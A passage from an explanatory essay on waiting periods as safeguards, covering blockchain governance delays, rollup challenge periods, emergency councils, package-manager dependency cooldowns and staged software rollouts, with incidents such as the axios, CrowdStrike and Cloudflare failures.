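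Dual governance is too new to show how stETH holders would behave in a serious dispute. If it works well, evidence may remain scarce, because LDO holders will avoid decisions they expect stETH holders to resist.

### A week to prove a result wrong

Another kind of blockchain delay allows time to check whether a computer has reported a result correctly. This is a narrower question than what should happen, which DAO voters argue about.

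Ethereum is slow and expensive, so many people trade on rollups, which process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum. Optimistic rollups, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, post results without proof. Ethereum accepts a result unless someone shows, within a challenge period of about seven days, that it is wrong. People can keep trading on the rollup during this period and have to wait only when they move money back to Ethereum.

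Ethereum can settle a dispute over a long computation by rerunning only one step of it. Suppose an operator reports the outcome of a trillion computing steps and a challenger gets a different answer. Software compares their results at the halfway point. If they agree there, the mistake must be in the second half; otherwise, it must be in the first. After 40 such halvings, only one step is left. Ethereum runs that step itself, and whichever side was wrong loses a deposit.

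This system needs only one honest challenger, because dishonest ones can't outvote a correct proof, however many there are. But as with AgentCity's checkers, adding challengers helps little if they all run the same faulty program.

The lone challenger also needs all the transaction data, working software, money for the deposit, and a way to get the challenge recorded on Ethereum before the week is over. The last requirement is a form of the synchrony assumption. Checking the result takes much less than seven days. Most of the week is there to protect challengers from an attacker who tries to keep their messages off the blockchain, and to give people time to respond if something unexpected goes wrong.

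It is less clear who will pay the challenger. Operators who expect to be caught won't cheat, so an honest checker may spend years looking for fraud without earning anything, and some checkers may eventually stop. Companies that keep large sums on a rollup have their own reason to continue, but each may assume that somebody else is checking.

Agent branches could use a similar challenge period for any task with a provably correct answer, such as applying an agreed formula to a set of bids. The challenge period wouldn't settle whether the formula was fair, because a computer couldn't check that by repeating a single step.

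### What people pay to leave early

A user who doesn't want to wait a week to withdraw funds from a rollup can sell the claim to a dealer. The dealer checks the rollup's transactions, pays the user on Ethereum within minutes, and collects the withdrawal seven days later. If the dealer could otherwise earn 5% a year, tying up $10,000 for a week costs about $9.60, or just under 0.1%. The dealer's fee also depends on competition, transaction costs and the risk that the dealer has made a mistake.

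This arrangement shortens the wait for one person, but the system still gives challengers their seven days. The dealer bears the loss if the result is false. Dealers can take that risk because they can check the result themselves.

The method works best for money, because dollars are interchangeable. Nobody can advance a unique digital artwork to its owner while the original is still waiting. A dealer could also do little to help someone who wants a DAO's new rule to apply sooner, because that delay is meant to keep the rule from affecting anyone in the meantime.

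### Does every emergency route become the way in?

Waiting periods are dangerous when something has already broken. At the end of August 2022, Compound's members approved a faulty update to its price feed, the software that tells its contracts what assets are worth. Fixing it through the ordinary process took at least another seven days. Organisations therefore often give a small group the power to act without waiting. On Arbitrum, for example, any nine of the 12 members of an elected Security Council can make an emergency change immediately, without a vote or a challenge period.

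One objection to waiting periods is that attackers will concentrate on whatever lets them skip the wait, and past cases give it a good deal of support. Beanstalk's attacker used its emergency function, and UPCX's used an administrator's account. Compound once had a similar weakness, although nobody is known to have exploited it. OpenZeppelin (2020) found that the guardian of an early version of Compound's voting system could cancel any pending decision and appoint a new administrator for the timelock, which imposes the waiting period. A thief with the guardian's key could therefore have taken control of the timelock.

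Removing all emergency powers would leave protocols unable to respond to other attacks. In August 2024 Optimism temporarily went back to relying on trusted operators after reviewers found flaws in its challenge system. A week-long challenge period offers little protection if the code that resolves challenges is broken. Beanstalk's developers also needed the power to pause the protocol after the theft.

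The answer depends on what the emergency group can do. Both Beanstalk's function and UPCX's account could start new actions, including transfers of money. ENS, a DAO that manages names on Ethereum, gave its security council only the power to cancel decisions, not to propose or change them. Members proposed the council after calculating that an attack on the ENS treasury could sometimes return three times what it cost. Someone who captured the council could obstruct ENS but couldn't use the veto to empty the treasury.

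Governance rules can also let someone lengthen the wait. OpenZeppelin (2024) reviewed rules for ZKsync, another rollup, that let a group of guardians extend one period for objections from three days to seven. A trusted legal entity can object during that time, but the code doesn't enforce the objection, which has an effect only if ZKsync's Security Council then refuses to approve the change.

The power to cancel or delay decisions can still do serious damage. A captured council could block the repair of a dangerous fault or demand payment for letting a decision through. Humpy's bargain with Compound shows how much withdrawing a threat can be worth. But a group that can only block or delay decisions is less valuable to an attacker than one that can move money immediately, and people usually have more time to replace it.

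As with AgentCity's panel, requiring more members to agree makes a council harder to capture but slower. Suppose each of 12 members has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour, independently of the others. The chance of reaching enough members in that hour is above 99.9% if five must agree, but 79% if nine must. A sensible council might therefore let five members pause a system but require nine to change it, since a wrongful pause is usually easier to undo than a wrongful change.

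Emergency powers can also come with an expiry date. Compound's Proposal Guardian has the power to veto proposals for a fixed term, and in 2025 that term twice ran out before anyone proposed to renew it. The second time, the power lapsed on 11 September, and Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) appeared three days later. If the review, vote and timelock still took seven days, Compound had no vetoer for at least ten days. The expiry date was public, so an attacker could have planned around it.

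In February 2026 Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) moved the next expiry to 28 February 2030, which makes such gaps much rarer. But if an attacker gains control of the committee's keys, voters may now have to wait years for its veto to lapse, because the attacker could presumably cancel any proposal to replace the committee.

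## Delayed software releases and the cost of waiting

Most software includes packages, which are code that other people wrote and published for anyone to use. A developer whose program has to fetch web pages might use axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week. Packages use other packages, so installing one can bring in hundreds. A package manager downloads them from a registry, a public collection such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. New versions become available there worldwide within seconds.

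Many updates reach users without anyone approving each one. Developers often let the package manager install the newest compatible version above a certain number. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) points out that this means trusting code nobody has published yet. Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot propose new versions, and some projects accept the proposals automatically. Half of the organisations in Datadog's data used at least one package within a day of its release.

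Software releases can be deliberately delayed in two ways. Under a release cooldown, users don't install a new version until it has been out for a set time. In a staged rollout, the publisher releases a change to a small share of machines and waits before each expansion to more. Both have the same problem as emergency powers in blockchain governance. Urgent repairs need a way to skip the delay, but something harmful may get through the same way.

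### A week before installing

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Attackers may control a popular package for weeks or months before they use it, but once they publish a malicious version, somebody usually finds it within hours or days. Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined were found in less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have outlasted them. A 14-day cooldown would have outlasted nine. The tenth, a backdoor in the compression tool xz, took about five weeks to find.

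Later incidents look similar. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which cooldowns could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions. In September 2025 an attacker poisoned chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had over 2 billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were available for roughly two hours.

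These lists include only attacks that somebody found, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Attackers can also adapt. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critical reply to Woodruff, asks whether the waits would still work if attackers expected their targets to update slowly. Datadog expects that patient attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period ends. Someone who read the code during the wait could still find the malware, but victims would have no damage to report yet.

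### The settings and their gaps

The package manager pnpm added a cooldown setting in September 2025, and several competitors followed within six months, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026). At first users had to switch the setting on. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* (2026) that pnpm 11 made a one-day wait the default. GitHub has since given Dependabot a three-day default.

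| Tool | Wait | What can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | 1 day by default | Packages the user lists |
| npm | None unless the user sets one | Packages the user lists |
| Dependabot | 3 days by default | Security updates |
| Hex, for the language Elixir | None unless the user sets one | Packages whose current version is retired or has a security advisory |
| Extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor | 2 hours by default | Manual updates, new installations and trusted publishers |

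The wait protects users only if it is counted from the date of release. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from the date the author finished the code, so code that is 100 days old but was released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown at once. Attackers can also avoid the wait by pointing an existing version label at different code. On 24 June 2026 an attacker redirected 23 version labels of a widely used build tool to malicious code, and projects that had relied on those labels for months ran it the next time they used the tool. Schneider recommends identifying such tools by a fingerprint of their code, which changes if the code does.

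*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects up to the end of April 2026, before the three-day default. Only 135 (9%) had set a cooldown, most commonly of seven days. Of the 75 that adopted one purely for security, 43 did so because an automatic checker had warned them about the missing setting. Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption and say the effects of cooldowns remain unknown. The estimates of attacks avoided therefore come from replaying past incidents, not from comparing projects with and without a cooldown.

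### Who looks during the wait?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install new versions first. Someone installs a bad version, has their passwords stolen and raises the alarm, which protects everyone still waiting. If only victims discovered bad versions and everyone waited seven days, the first victim would appear a week later and the cooldown would protect nobody.

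Woodruff replied in a Lobsters thread started by the user carlana that he was relying on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly and can find it without anyone falling victim first. One of his examples was LiteLLM, a Python package that attackers poisoned in March 2026. But FutureSearch, a company that discovered the malware, says it did so because a bug in the malicious code crashed a machine. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this bug.

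The attack on axios a week later supports Woodruff better. The attacker put the malware in a separate package. According to Trend Micro, a harmless version of that package appeared at 05:57 UTC on 30 March, so that it wouldn't look brand new, and the malicious version followed at 23:59. A scanner run by the security firm Socket flagged it within six minutes, according to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*. The attacker had not yet released the versions of axios that would install it. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) dates the attack on axios users from 00:21 to 03:25, when npm removed the packages. The warning therefore came about a quarter of an hour before the attack began, but npm took more than three hours after that to act. A half-day cooldown would have lasted longer than this delay.

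Research on scanners also suggests that they can catch malicious packages without anyone being harmed first. The scanner in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with only two false alarms a day. But *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 malicious PyPI packages that were missing from two security databases, OSV and Snyk. Users downloaded them 39,420 times in three months. A cooldown would not have stopped a package that was still unreported when the cooldown ended.

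Woodruff's reply is therefore strongest for popular packages, which security firms have good reason to watch. A waiting period works only if somebody is assigned to look and somebody can act on what they find. Synthetify's token holders had seven days to examine a theft, and nobody did. An agent constitution that requires each act to be published for ten minutes should name the agent or person who reads it, and give that reader a way to stop the act.

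The free-riding essay proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new version for a few days before distributing it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing". A queue would protect even people who have never heard of cooldowns. The registry could also notify the package's maintainers, who would immediately recognize a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that a queue is the better design but thinks registries would resist the work of deciding which urgent fixes could skip it.

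### Releasing to a few machines first

Some faults appear only when software runs, so inspectors may miss them however long they have. In a staged rollout, the publisher looks for these faults by releasing the software to a few machines first. This exposes some users to the faults for the benefit of the rest, but the publisher can choose a small group, watch it and stop the rollout.

CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many companies' computers, sent out a file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 without staging the release. The file required the software to check a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had been affected by then. Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that no longer started properly, and staff had to fix many of them by hand.

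CrowdStrike's review found that an automatic check had passed the faulty file because the check itself had a bug. Customers could already choose to stay a version or two behind on the main software, but the files that described new threats went to everyone at once to allow a fast response. CrowdStrike now releases those files in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

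The rarer a fault is, the more machines the first stage of a rollout needs to include. A handful is enough to expose a file that crashes every machine. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, the first stage needs about 30,000 machines for a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once. Malware that quietly copies passwords may cause no visible fault, so a staged rollout can't replace inspection.

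Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, released its software in monitored stages but could send configuration changes to its whole network almost immediately. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handled traffic, so the software failed and many websites were unreachable for about three hours.

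On 5 December Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out, in stages, a change to protect customers from a severe flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off through the configuration system, which didn't release changes in stages. Switching it off looked harmless because the tool didn't affect customers' traffic, but it triggered an old bug that, for roughly 25 minutes, caused errors for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Later that month the company promised to put configuration changes through the same monitored stages as software.

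### When the update is the repair

Cloudflare had good reason to hurry. React's developers had disclosed the flaw on 3 December, and Amazon's security staff reported attempts to exploit it within hours. A website that waited three days for the fix would have been exposed the whole time.

AI could make it more dangerous to delay software updates. When a fix to public code comes out, an attacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, and a capable model can presumably do that faster than a person. But *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* reports that Seth Larson, who asked for the article, wants every package manager to support cooldowns so that people have time to respond to "autonomous exploitation". Each concern is reasonable, because faster attacks make it more dangerous both to install a malicious update early and to install a genuine fix late.

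Most tools exempt security fixes from the wait. For a security update, Dependabot skips its own wait and overrides those set in the package managers pnpm and Yarn. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that without such an arrangement, cooldowns can deadlock with the tools that deliver fixes. Schneider warns that some configurations of Renovate, another update bot, hold back security fixes unless the user explicitly exempts them.

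An exemption that depends on a public security advisory can also start late. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that about 83% of vulnerabilities in npm packages have a fix before the vulnerability is published. Until the advisory appears, the fix looks like any other update. If a fix comes out on Monday and the advisory on Wednesday, a project with a three-day cooldown can install the fix on Wednesday, two days late. If the advisory comes out a month later, the project can still install the fix on Thursday as an ordinary update. The cooldown never adds more than three days, but an attacker who studied the fix on Monday can exploit the vulnerability throughout that delay.

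Many projects lose more time through inattention than a short waiting period would add. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, finds that projects usually miss fixes released before disclosure because they follow their routine update schedule. Most of the delay comes before anyone proposes the update. Delays were shortest in projects where Dependabot proposed each new version as it came out, but few projects used it this way. A project that starts using such a bot, even with a three-day wait, might get fixes sooner than before.

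### Checking the exemption

*On dependency cooldowns* describes how an attacker could abuse the exemption. After taking over a package, the attacker publishes a malicious version and registers a vulnerability in an earlier one, so that users hurry to install the "fix". GitHub reviews advisories before Dependabot acts on them, which makes this harder. But an advisory can be accurate about the old version even when the new one is malicious, so somebody has to check the new version too.

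A trusted publisher's name isn't enough to show that a release is safe. VS Code lets extensions from Microsoft skip its two-hour delay, yet in May 2026 an attacker published three malicious versions of an official Microsoft package on PyPI. Schneider reports that they stayed up for about two hours.

A hurried repair is also hard for software to distinguish from an attack. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a pnpm rule that blocks a release if it carries weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. The rule isn't a cooldown, but it has the same problem. It blocked 16 installations of popular packages, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Attackers with the access seen in past incidents could have got 15 of 17 flagged releases through by adding the missing evidence. No variant of the rule could distinguish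 a recent hand-published fix from an attack.

The exemption can at least be narrow. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, is testing a design in which the user names the exact version that may skip the wait, so the next release still has to wait. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports that developers at the software security company Semgrep can set their own exemptions. This is convenient, but a false advisory could easily fool a developer who is rushing to fix a reported flaw. A second person could confirm with the maintainers that they made the release, and compare the code changes with the flaw they are supposed to fix. For a small fix, these checks might take an hour, compared with a three-day wait. During that hour, the publisher of an urgent update could also try it on 1% of machines.
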